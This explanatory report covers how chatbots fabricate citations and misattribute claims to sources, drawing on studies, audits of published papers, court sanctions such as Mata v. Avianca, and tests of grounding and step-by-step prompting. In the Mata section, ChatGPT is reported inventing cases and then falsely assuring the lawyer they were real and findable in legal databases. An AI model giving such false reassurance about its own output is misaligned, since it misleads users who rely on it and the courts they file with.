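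A reference that gets a real paper's details wrong can look just like a reference to an invented paper until somebody searches for it. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) examined 423 real-world references that earlier researchers had labelled as hallucinated. It traced 252 of them each to a single real work, and in 185 of those only the author names were wrong. It couldn't confidently match the other 171 to any work. The collection doesn't record whether a model with search wrote the references, so it can't be used to estimate how often search fails, but it does show why a reader should search by title before concluding that a paper is fake.

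### Whether the source supports the sentence

A correct reference to a real paper is no use as evidence if the paper doesn't support the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, measured how often this happens with a system called SourceCheckup. They put 800 common medical questions to seven models and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained something the cited sources didn't fully support.

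Web search solved the problem of dead links but largely failed to solve the problem of unsupported statements. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one. The unsupported statements must have clustered in certain responses, because if they had fallen at random, a response with five statements would have contained at least one about 83% of the time. The 2024 version of the project also found unsupported statements in nearly half of the responses from GPT-4 with search, which invented no links.

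A statement can be true even if the source cited for it doesn't support it. For example, a chatbot may give the correct dose of a drug but link to a page that doesn't mention the dose, so the reader can't use the link to check it.

General search products have the same weakness. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) audited AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which read many pages and write a long report. The products included Perplexity, Copilot, Gemini and versions of ChatGPT. Citation accuracy, roughly the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to, ranged from 40% to 80%. The deep research tools were less overconfident than the AI search engines but still made many unsupported statements and gave one-sided answers to debatable questions.

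Companies that sell legal research tools have had a strong reason to prevent fabricated answers, because their customers sign court filings. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered Stanford study, tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that draw on databases of real legal documents. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, which was better than GPT-4 alone but well short of the sellers' claims. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so even an answer that cited a real case could count. These figures are for products from more than two years ago and may not reflect current error rates.

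Some failures are harder to spot because the source supports part of the sentence. Singha Roy and colleagues call it "smoothing" when a report turns mixed or limited evidence into a firm conclusion. In one example, a report recommended three ways to make AI models more efficient and said that together they would keep a very large model fast. The cited papers covered the techniques separately, and none showed that the gains add up when the techniques are combined.

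To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent search the cited documents for passages that supported a claim, and another search for passages that limited or contradicted it. A third model then scored the claim from 1 (faithful) to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as materially misleading. The share of materially misleading claims ranged from 23% to 93% across seven systems and four sets of questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did best and Google's Gemini Deep Research did worst.

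These shares are probably too high. When a person rescored a sample without knowing which system had written each claim, they agreed with only 62% of the scoring model's "misleading" verdicts. The ranking of systems may be more reliable than the percentages, since the same model scored them all.

Even a page that fully supports the sentence can be a poor choice. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, also raises the question of whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose. A trial in healthy young men may support a sentence about a drug but be a bad guide for an 80-year-old who takes four others.

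### Whether answers contain fewer errors

Readers who never click the links still benefit if search makes the answer itself more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model in August 2025, compared several models with web browsing on and off. The models wrote long answers to questions about concepts, about specific people or things, and about the lives of notable individuals. OpenAI's o3 then listed every factual claim and checked it online. Two charts that accompany the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the share of claims that were false:

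| Share of claims that were false | o3, browsing off | o3, browsing on | GPT-5 Thinking, browsing off | GPT-5 Thinking, browsing on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Specific people or things | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing helped most with biographies, which are full of dates and places that follow no pattern and are the hardest for models to memorise. It helped much less with broad concepts. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. GPT-5 Thinking without browsing made fewer errors on all three sets than o3 with browsing.

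OpenAI built the models, ran the test and supplied the grader, o3, which graded its own answers as well as its successor's. The questions were also cleaner than everyday ones. With browsing on, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, according to *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. OpenAI used a different grading procedure there and gave no matching figure with browsing off, so the benefit of browsing in ordinary use is unmeasured. None of these tests checked whether the links supported the claims.

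### Instructions that tie the answer to a text

A user who already has the relevant document can paste it in and add "answer only from this document". The model then has the full text and doesn't need to search. The *Paper Pilot* writing system was tested directly for fabrication. It produced no fabricated references when restricted to four supplied papers, but it combined that restriction with several other rules.

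To separate the effect of the text from the effect of the instructions, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 research questions under four conditions. In two conditions, search was off and the model received the full text of the documents it had cited earlier. In two, the prompt included instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence.

| Share of claims rated misleading | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
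|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search, with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents, with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Either change alone helped somewhat, and the two together cut the share by more than half for both models. An instruction to respect the evidence can do little if the model has only seen excerpts. The reports written from full documents were longer and contained only slightly fewer conclusions, so the models did not improve their scores by saying less. This test measured exaggeration rather than fabrication, and the models were told to use careful wording rather than to avoid outside knowledge.

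With "quote the passage first," the user asks the model to copy the relevant sentences before it answers. The answer then depends partly on the quotation, and the user can search the document for it. If the exact words aren't there, the model has altered or invented them. A genuine quotation can still mislead if the next sentence in the document qualifies it. Anthropic recommends the technique for long documents and reported in a September 2023 case study, *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window*, that it made Claude's answers more accurate. The Claude models of that time have since been replaced.

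In a side experiment, Singha Roy and colleagues tried something similar with two newer models. They gave each model its own draft reports to revise, along with passages that other agents had extracted from the cited documents. A separate grader scored the reports against expert-written criteria. Luna's score rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0. These gains were about as large as, or larger than, those from the full documents, which were five to ten times as long. Revising with no added text raised scores by about one point or less. Extracted passages can therefore replace a long document, at least when the extraction also looks for evidence against the draft. The criteria measured the overall quality of the reports, so the gains don't show that the models made up fewer facts.

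Adding "according to Wikipedia" to a question works differently, because a closed-book model can't consult Wikipedia. The phrase makes the model more likely to use wording that resembles Wikipedia's. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *"According to . . ."*, found that such prompts increased the overlap between a model's answers and the text of the named source, and often improved task performance too. Their main score counts matching strings of text, which is only a proxy for truth. An answer can share many phrases with an encyclopedia and still give the wrong year, which "according to Wikipedia" would then falsely attribute to Wikipedia.

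*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes Highlighted Chain of Thought, which grounds the answer in the question. The model first rewrites the question with tags around the key facts, then reasons towards an answer, tagging each place where it uses one of them. In one example, a maths problem asked for the largest value of an expression but fixed all the variables, three of them at zero. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 1.5 Flash ignored the fixed values and gave a large number, but with tags it used them and correctly answered zero.

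Nguyen and colleagues report that the method cut Gemini 1.5 Flash's average hallucination score from 21.22 to 14.92 on five sets of maths, logic and reading problems. The score comes from SelfCheckGPT, which runs the same prompt several times and treats statements that keep changing as likely hallucinations. It doesn't check answers against the facts, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time gets a good score. Nguyen and colleagues also note that tagging makes answers more uniform whether or not they are correct.

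Accuracy is better evidence, and it also rose. The average gain across five now-outdated models was two to three percentage points on most kinds of task and about 11 on puzzles with altered conditions. All of the prompts included eight worked examples, so the study didn't test the effect of simply typing "highlight the facts you use." The main tasks also supplied most of the facts needed, so it's unclear whether tagging would prevent an invented date or reference.

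The highlights cut the average time participants took to check an answer by about 25%, from 62 seconds to 47, and made them better at recognising correct answers. But they also made participants more likely to believe the model when it was wrong.

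## Invented citations in court filings and published papers

US courts decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so lawyers cite those decisions in their filings. A citation usually gives the names of the parties, the court, the year, and the volume and page where the decision appears. A language model can invent a citation in this format as easily as it can invent a journal reference, and since 2023 lawyers have repeatedly submitted invented citations to judges. A few of the resulting rulings record what the lawyers typed into the chatbot.

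### What the lawyer typed in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline for claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused ("tolled") the deadline. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Kevin Castel pieced together Schwartz's research from his testimony and chat history, and published the findings on 22 June 2023.

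Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". In his first prompt, he told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the Montreal Convention. ChatGPT's reply cited no cases. It described the treaty and the bankruptcy rules, said the answer depended on the country where the suit was filed, and then asserted that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline.

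Schwartz then typed "provide case law in support" and asked for "specific holdings in federal cases". His later prompts included "show me more cases" and "give me some cases". Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

Sidhu and colleagues saw the same sequence in four of their nine chatbots, which gave references only on request. But Schwartz also specified in his prompts the conclusion that the cases had to support, and Avianca's lawyers said that Mata had cited no existing authority for that conclusion. If no such decision exists, a model can only decline to answer, offer something that doesn't fit, or invent a case.

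ChatGPT gave Schwartz summaries and excerpts, but never a full decision. The excerpt from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* named three real appeals judges, one of them from a different court. Its docket number (the court's identifier for a case) belonged to one real case, and its volume and page numbers belonged to another. The text began with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switched to a complaint by Anish Varghese that an airline had kept him off an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent and apparently confused the District of Columbia with Washington state.

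Like the marketing article that GPT-4.1 invented for Niimi, these decisions combined real parts that did not belong together. They were also much longer than a journal reference, which gave readers more chances to notice that something was wrong, but nobody on Mata's side noticed. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing after checking its style but without reading any of the cases.

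Schwartz searched for *Varghese* but could not find it. He told the court he thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up." Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they could not locate most of the cases. When Castel ordered copies in April, Mata's lawyers submitted the excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and whether the others were fake. It replied that the cases were real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the earlier confusion and claimed to have found the case "upon double-checking", according to PhilSTAR Life.

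It is unclear whether these answers misled him. In *Affidavit*, Schwartz (2023) swore in May that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which implied that he had asked before relying on the cases. In June he said instead that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the conflicting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

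Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a combined $5,000. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge credited with a fake opinion, enclosing the opinion. The fine also covered the lawyers' conduct after the original mistake, and Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had admitted the problem when Avianca first raised it.

### Other rulings that describe the prompts

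In January 2025, lawyers suing Walmart and an electric-bike company asked a federal court to exclude evidence from the trial. Eight of the nine cases they cited did not exist. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), one of the lawyers had uploaded a draft to MX2.law, an AI tool launched by their firm, Morgan & Morgan. He told it to "add more case law regarding motions in limine", the technical name for such requests. He also asked for a paragraph on excluding the suggestion that a discarded cigarette had started a fire, and told the tool to "Include case law from federal court in Wyoming to support exclusion".

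That last prompt specifies the court, the kind of evidence and the outcome. Each condition reduces the number of real decisions that could qualify, but doesn't make an invented one harder to write. The lawyer also asked for cases on the general requirements for such motions, which are routine, so real decisions must have been available for at least part of his request.

The court described MX2.law as an in-house database, but did not establish whether the tool searched real cases or which model it used. A lawyer could easily have assumed that a law firm's own tool would supply real cases. The firm had trained its staff not to use the software in this way, and after the incident it added a notice that users must verify the output.

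The fake citations lacked page numbers for the specific passages, and gave only the year where a Westlaw or Lexis citation needs the full date. The judge thought two other lawyers, who had let their names go on the motions without reading them, could have spotted these flaws. But lawyers can't count on fake citations having such flaws, because Walters and Wilder found no difference in formatting between ChatGPT's real and invented references.

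Walmart's lawyers produced a screenshot of ChatGPT apparently recognising one of the fake cases. The judge pointed out that earlier messages in the conversation might have prompted that response. By then, the plaintiffs' lawyers had withdrawn the motions, admitted the error and paid their opponents' fees for dealing with it. The court fined the lawyer who drafted the motions $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined the other two $1,000 each.

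In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which the California Court of Appeal decided on 12 September 2025, most of the cases cited in the main brief existed, but 21 of the brief's 23 quotations from them were made up. A search for the case names would not have exposed the fake quotations attributed to real cases. The lawyer needed to check the quotations against the decisions, which he had not read. The court fined him $10,000.

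The lawyer said he had asked ChatGPT only for better writing. "I asked it to enhance the writing, the wording," he told the Daily Journal (*State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI 'hallucinations'*, 2025). In a report carried by LAist, he said he had not known that ChatGPT would add case citations. If so, ChatGPT supplied fabricated citations without being asked, unlike the four chatbots in Sidhu and colleagues' test.

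The California Court of Appeal did not reproduce any prompts, and its opinion only partly supports the lawyer's account. At the hearing, he said he had written the drafts himself and "enhanced" them with ChatGPT. But in his written response he said he had relied on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which sounds more like asking it for legal sources to cite. He had also run the text through other AI platforms to check for errors, and he named Claude, Gemini and Grok among the tools he used, any of which could have added a quotation.

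Even if the press account is accurate, it doesn't contradict the laboratory results. Sidhu and colleagues asked short questions about surgery, while this lawyer supplied a legal brief. Briefs normally quote earlier decisions, and a draft that already cites cases makes further citations likely. Asking a chatbot to make a brief look more professional could therefore add quotations, even if the user never mentioned them. Comparing a document's references before and after a chatbot polishes it can reveal any that were added or changed.

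Some fabricated citations reach a filing without anyone asking a chatbot for cases. The ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases breaks down how errors occurred* describes an Oregon firm that used AI to outline its arguments but, according to its lawyer, banned it for research and drafting. The staff found few supporting cases on Westlaw and Lexis, so they turned to ordinary search engines, where they found what looked like genuine legal analysis. They copied its citations and some of its wording into the brief.

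The Oregon staff, like Schwartz, looked elsewhere after a legal database did not give them what they needed. Civil Rights Corps' *Kjoller v Superior Court Scholars Amicus Letter* (2026) quotes a passage from *Noland* suggesting that fabrication may be more likely when "little to no existing authorities" clearly satisfy the request. The court had not tested this explanation, but it is plausible, and it means that lawyers whose database search finds nothing should be more suspicious of a chatbot that finds several cases at once.

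### The duty to check, and heavier penalties

Courts have punished these filings under existing rules. Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming stressed that the signer can't delegate this duty, so it fined the two lawyers who had trusted an experienced colleague and had never seen the motions.

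California's appeal court was stricter, saying that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". A notice from the Oregon Courts requires anyone who uses generative AI for a filing, including people without a lawyer, to verify that every cited case exists and that every quotation appears in the case. The notice also treats facts with no basis in the record, and real cases cited for something unrelated to them, as fabricated authority.

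The duty still applies to lawyers who use specialist products. In *Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, summarised this case and several others. The warning is consistent with the Stanford study of legal research products, which found hallucinations in every tool it tested.

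The heaviest penalties have followed repeated fabrications or attempts to hide them. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a woman sued her two brothers for control of the family's Oregon winery and sought $12 million, the ABA Journal reported. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) counts 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations in her side's filings, across three briefs over five months. In December 2025, Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke dismissed her claims permanently. Her side had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support, which Clarke called a coverup.

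According to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), Clarke ordered two lawyers to pay a total of $110,204.38 in rulings from December 2025 and March 2026. Of this, $15,500 was a fine, and the remaining $94,704.38 (about 86%) went towards the defendants' legal fees. The total therefore depends heavily on how much work the defendants' lawyers had done, and is a poor measure of how severely the judge viewed the fabrication. Proceedings were still under way in October 2026, so the amount could change.

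Later financial penalties have been smaller, but some sanctions have been just as serious for the case. In October 2026, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case. The lawyer had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In September 2026, a judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs over fictitious citations in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

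The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had made up police testimony. Anyone can search a public database to see whether a cited case exists, but checking testimony requires the record of that trial.

People do not always check their citations after being caught using invented ones. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes plaintiffs whose documents, prepared with a product called LegalAI, cited nonexistent cases and contained fake quotations. Less than 12 hours after the court ordered them to respond, they filed a declaration citing at least four more nonexistent cases. The court dismissed their petition.

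Several courts have said that honesty could have reduced the penalty. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said, in a ruling quoted by Vaquill, that a more forthcoming response would probably have brought a lesser sanction. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing. Sanctions therefore depend on the lawyers' conduct as well as the chatbot's errors.

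### What the number of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of these decisions. It roughly tripled in nine months. The list had 719 cases in January 2026, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), and 1,455 in May. By 12 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill.

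Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on content invented by AI. Most involve fake citations, but other AI-generated arguments also count. A few entries concern alleged but unconfirmed AI use, and Charlotin calls including them a judgment call. The list leaves out fabrications that only the opposing side alleged, and it is not meant to cover every fake citation in court filings.

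An entry doesn't always mean that a court punished a lawyer. Vaquill downloaded the data and counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, and others ended in a warning or an order to explain. A dollar amount appeared in 158 of them, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in *Couvrette*.

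The data is also a poor guide to which chatbot is safest. About four in five of the entries involving lawyers (466 of 587) list the AI tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common name among the rest, but a popular product will appear more often even if it fabricates no more than its rivals. Roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold specifically to lawyers.

US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by 12 October 2026. More lawyers may have been using AI, judges and opponents may have become better at spotting its mistakes, or Charlotin may have found more of the decisions. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations or establish that newer models fabricate more often than older ones.

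The figures also can't be converted into a fabrication rate, because nobody knows how many filings were AI-assisted. The 361 entries would be 0.36% of 100,000 such filings, but less than 0.004% of 10 million. Judges don't hear about it when a lawyer looks up a chatbot's cases and deletes the fakes, or when the cases are all real. The count also excludes fakes that nobody noticed, as nearly happened in *Noland*. The opposing lawyer told the Daily Journal that he had been too busy with his own briefs to check the citations, and learned of the problem from the court.

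Measuring a hallucination rate requires asking a known number of questions and checking every answer. Civil Rights Corps cites an early study of legal questions in which models hallucinated between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Those models are long out of date, but the study could count correct answers as well as hallucinated ones.

The recorded prompts also can't show which wording is most dangerous. Other lawyers have surely typed "show me more cases" and then checked the results, but their prompts don't appear in any ruling. The court cases do prove that invented citations can get past an experienced lawyer, a colleague who signs the document and sometimes the opponent.

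### Fabricated references in published papers

Researchers who audit published papers can partly avoid this problem because they can also count the papers without fake references. For *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at leading AI and computer security venues. They found invalid or fabricated references in 604 papers (1.07%) and reported an 80.9% increase in 2025.

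The early papers in that set came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and people made mistakes in references long before then. The increase in 2025 is therefore better evidence of an effect from AI than the overall figure is. The 1.07% is also a share of papers. If each of the 604 papers had one bad reference, about 0.03% of all references in the set would be bad.

The share is far lower than in the same project's benchmark of models, presumably because researchers took most of their references from databases, earlier papers or their own reading. Some will have used a chatbot and removed the references it invented before submitting. An audit of published papers counts only the fabrications that survived, so it can't show how many references a chatbot wrote.

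Audits can also overcount invented citations by misreading references. The software extracts each reference from a paper's text, separates the title from the authors and journal, and searches for a match. If it cuts a title short or runs two references together, it may fail to find a real article. In one re-audit from January 2026, the estimate fell from 17% to about 0.14% after the auditors fixed extraction errors.

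Even rare software errors can produce many false alarms in the largest audits. In 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of 2.5 million papers, and another audit covered 111 million references. If software misread one reference in a thousand, an audit of 111 million would produce 111,000 false alarms. People therefore need to check a sample of the apparent fabrications against the original papers.

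That check can still leave doubt about what counts as a fabrication. Many of the supposedly hallucinated references in *CITEANCHOR* were real works with the wrong authors, an error that may have come from a chatbot, a person or a faulty database record. Other fabrications are harder to explain away, such as the 50 that Topaz and colleagues took from published biomedical papers.

Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers to find out how bad references get through. Of the 94 who gave usable responses, 41.5% said they copied BibTeX entries without checking them. Among those who reviewed papers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly. The survey was small and self-reported, but it suggests that many authors leave the checking to reviewers, who often don't check thoroughly either.

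## Asking the model to think step by step

Asking the model to "think step by step", which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting, makes it write more text before the answer. The technique became popular in 2022 for maths and logic problems, and users now recommend it for factual questions too.

### Why writing out steps can help

Suppose a school buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 57 of them. A model that answers straight away has to produce the number left, 279, without writing any intermediate steps. A model that reasons first can write "14 × 24 = 336", which leaves only 336 − 57 to work out. Its next words depend on the text so far, including the 336, so mistakes carry over too. If the model writes 326 instead, it will get 269 even if it subtracts correctly.

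Step-by-step prompting can also help a model combine two facts it knows. If a user asks which river runs through the capital of Hungary, the model can write "Budapest" first and then only has to recall the river there. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) found that models used their stored facts less when answering two-part questions than when answering a simple question about each fact. Step-by-step reasoning increased their use of those facts, though the effect varied between models.

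Experiments published in 2026 found that reasoning often helps models answer questions about a single fact, even though such questions have no steps to work through. For example, the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington in 2018. No calculation leads to that year, so a model has to retrieve it.

### How reasoning can help a model remember

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. The models answered 2,000 short factual questions from memory, and all three did better with reasoning on.

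Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong year, 2019, for Pennington's induction. With reasoning, it gave the right year, even though its chain of thought did little more than restate the question and plan a web search it could not run. The researchers then replaced the chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and the model still gave the right year. When the phrase appeared only once, the model got the year wrong again.

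This meaningless filler raised the model's accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. With its real reasoning, the model scored only slightly higher, at 27.9% and 56.9%. The filler probably helps because every extra word gives the model another round of computation before it has to answer. On the first set, though, the benefit declined once the filler grew beyond about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

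The content of the reasoning can also help. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings and correctly arrived at Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its own list, leaving out the statement that contained the answer. It answered correctly again, but when given filler of similar length instead, it named the seventh king. Recalling related facts apparently makes the answer easier to retrieve.

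The model can also invent those related facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a second model with web search to check the facts in each chain of thought. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right in 41.4% of runs whose facts were all correct, but in only 26.4% of runs with at least one false fact. The figures for the second set were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, which would explain part of the gap. The gap narrowed but remained when they compared runs of the same question.

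Whether reasoning can recover a fact depends heavily on whether the model learned it in training. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to reliably recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11–12% with it.

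In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most about 20% of those that were not stored. Reasoning helped most with obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts rose by 20.1 percentage points for rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for popular ones.

These gains probably reduced false answers. More than 95% of responses were clearly right or clearly wrong, so most of the extra right answers must have replaced wrong ones. But the recovery figures come from models with built-in reasoning, so they don't measure what an ordinary model gains when a user types "think step by step". The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers probably included in the training data. A model is less likely to have stored the closing date of a small local mill, and if it hasn't, reasoning can do little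 to recover it.

### When reasoning loses the right answer

Reasoning can raise a model's overall score while causing it to miss some questions it would have answered correctly without reasoning. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (July 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for such questions by running five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, once with thinking on and once with it off.

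| Share of all TriviaQA questions | Wrong answer became right with thinking | Right answer became wrong with thinking | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 6.94 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 6.32 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 4.24 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 3.70 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 3.95 points |

With thinking, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 52.18% to 56.42%. It corrected about a quarter of the answers it had got wrong without thinking, but it got about one in seven of its previously correct answers wrong.

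One of the lost answers was about which country administers Christmas Island. The model correctly answered Australia without thinking, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. When a right answer was lost, the chain of thought often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Wang and colleagues argue that when a model is unsure of a fact, more thinking gives it no new evidence and can lead it to unsupported associations.

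The table may overstate how often thinking changes an answer. The models' outputs were partly random, so some answers would have changed between two runs in the same mode, and the table includes those changes. The net gain is more reliable because random changes go in both directions. The scoring also counted anything but a right answer as wrong, so a few "wrong" answers may have been abstentions.

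The gains were smaller on harder questions. On SimpleQA, the 8B model's accuracy rose only from 4.16% to 5.04%. Across six sets of questions, its average rose from 25.72% to 27.59%. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which questions would benefit from thinking, and had the model think only on those. This approach scored 26.63%, worse than thinking every time. If a trained classifier cannot reliably tell when thinking will do harm, a user looking at a single question is unlikely to do better.

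### Tests of the typed instruction

In the experiments with Gemini and Qwen, the researchers switched reasoning on in the software. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, June 2025), published by the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, instead tested the instruction that users type. The models answered each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry 25 times under each of three conditions. One prompt added "Think step by step." Another said "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The third gave no instruction about reasoning.

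Ordinary models generally did better on average with the step-by-step prompt than with the direct one. The gain was 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 4.4% for GPT-4o mini, which was too small to rule out chance. Replies took 5 to 15 seconds longer.

A stricter score counted a question only if the model got it right all 25 times. On that score, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1% and GPT-4o did not change significantly, but the other three ordinary models got worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell by 17.2%. A model's average can rise while its strict score falls. For example, if it goes from 10 right answers out of 25 to 20 on one question, and from 25 to 24 on another, its average improves, but the number of questions it gets right every time drops from one to zero.

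The comparison with the direct prompt also exaggerates what a user gains by adding the phrase, because most users don't forbid explanations. Many of the models wrote out some reasoning when given no instruction, and for those models adding the phrase made little difference.

None of these results measures fabrication. The right answer was always among the options, so a model could score well without recalling a name or date unaided. An invented fact in the reasoning would have affected the score only if it led the model to a wrong option.

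*Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates* (Barkley and van der Merwe, 2024), an earlier comparison of prompting methods, has the same limitation. It tested chain of thought on 1,319 school maths problems using a small version of Llama 3. At the lowest of three randomness settings, chain of thought scored 75.21%, against 78.14% for a control prompt that let the model decide whether to show its reasoning. The control also did better at the other two settings. Barkley and van der Merwe suggest that requiring the steps in a fixed format may have hurt performance. They ran each test only three times and did not test the differences for statistical significance. The study is now dated, and it provides little evidence about invented facts because it tested several other methods on trivia questions, but not chain of thought.

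### Whether reasoning prevents invented citations

*GhostCite* measured invented references, and Xu and colleagues conclude that chain of thought had no consistent effect on them. But they turned it on together with web search, so either setting could have caused GPT-5's much worse result with both on. The combination made little difference for most of the 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4's share of invalid references, for example, went from 21.43% to 22.25%. Even in those models, one setting could have helped while the other did equal harm.

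The prompt also told the models to output only a list of references in a computer-readable format, with no explanations or other text, so a model without built-in reasoning could not write out a chain of thought without breaking the instructions. Separating the effects of search and reasoning would require testing each one alone and letting the model write its reasoning before the list.

Even then, reasoning might help less with references than with arithmetic, because a model can't calculate a volume number or a list of co-authors. Reasoning could help a model recall a reference it has learned, but it could also help the model make up a more plausible fake.

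### Whether reasoning models fabricate more

Researchers disagree about whether built-in reasoning makes models hallucinate more. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about things that don't exist, which comes close to measuring fabrication directly. Reasoning models had higher hallucination rates than other models. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether something existed, but failed substantially more often on the other types of prompt.

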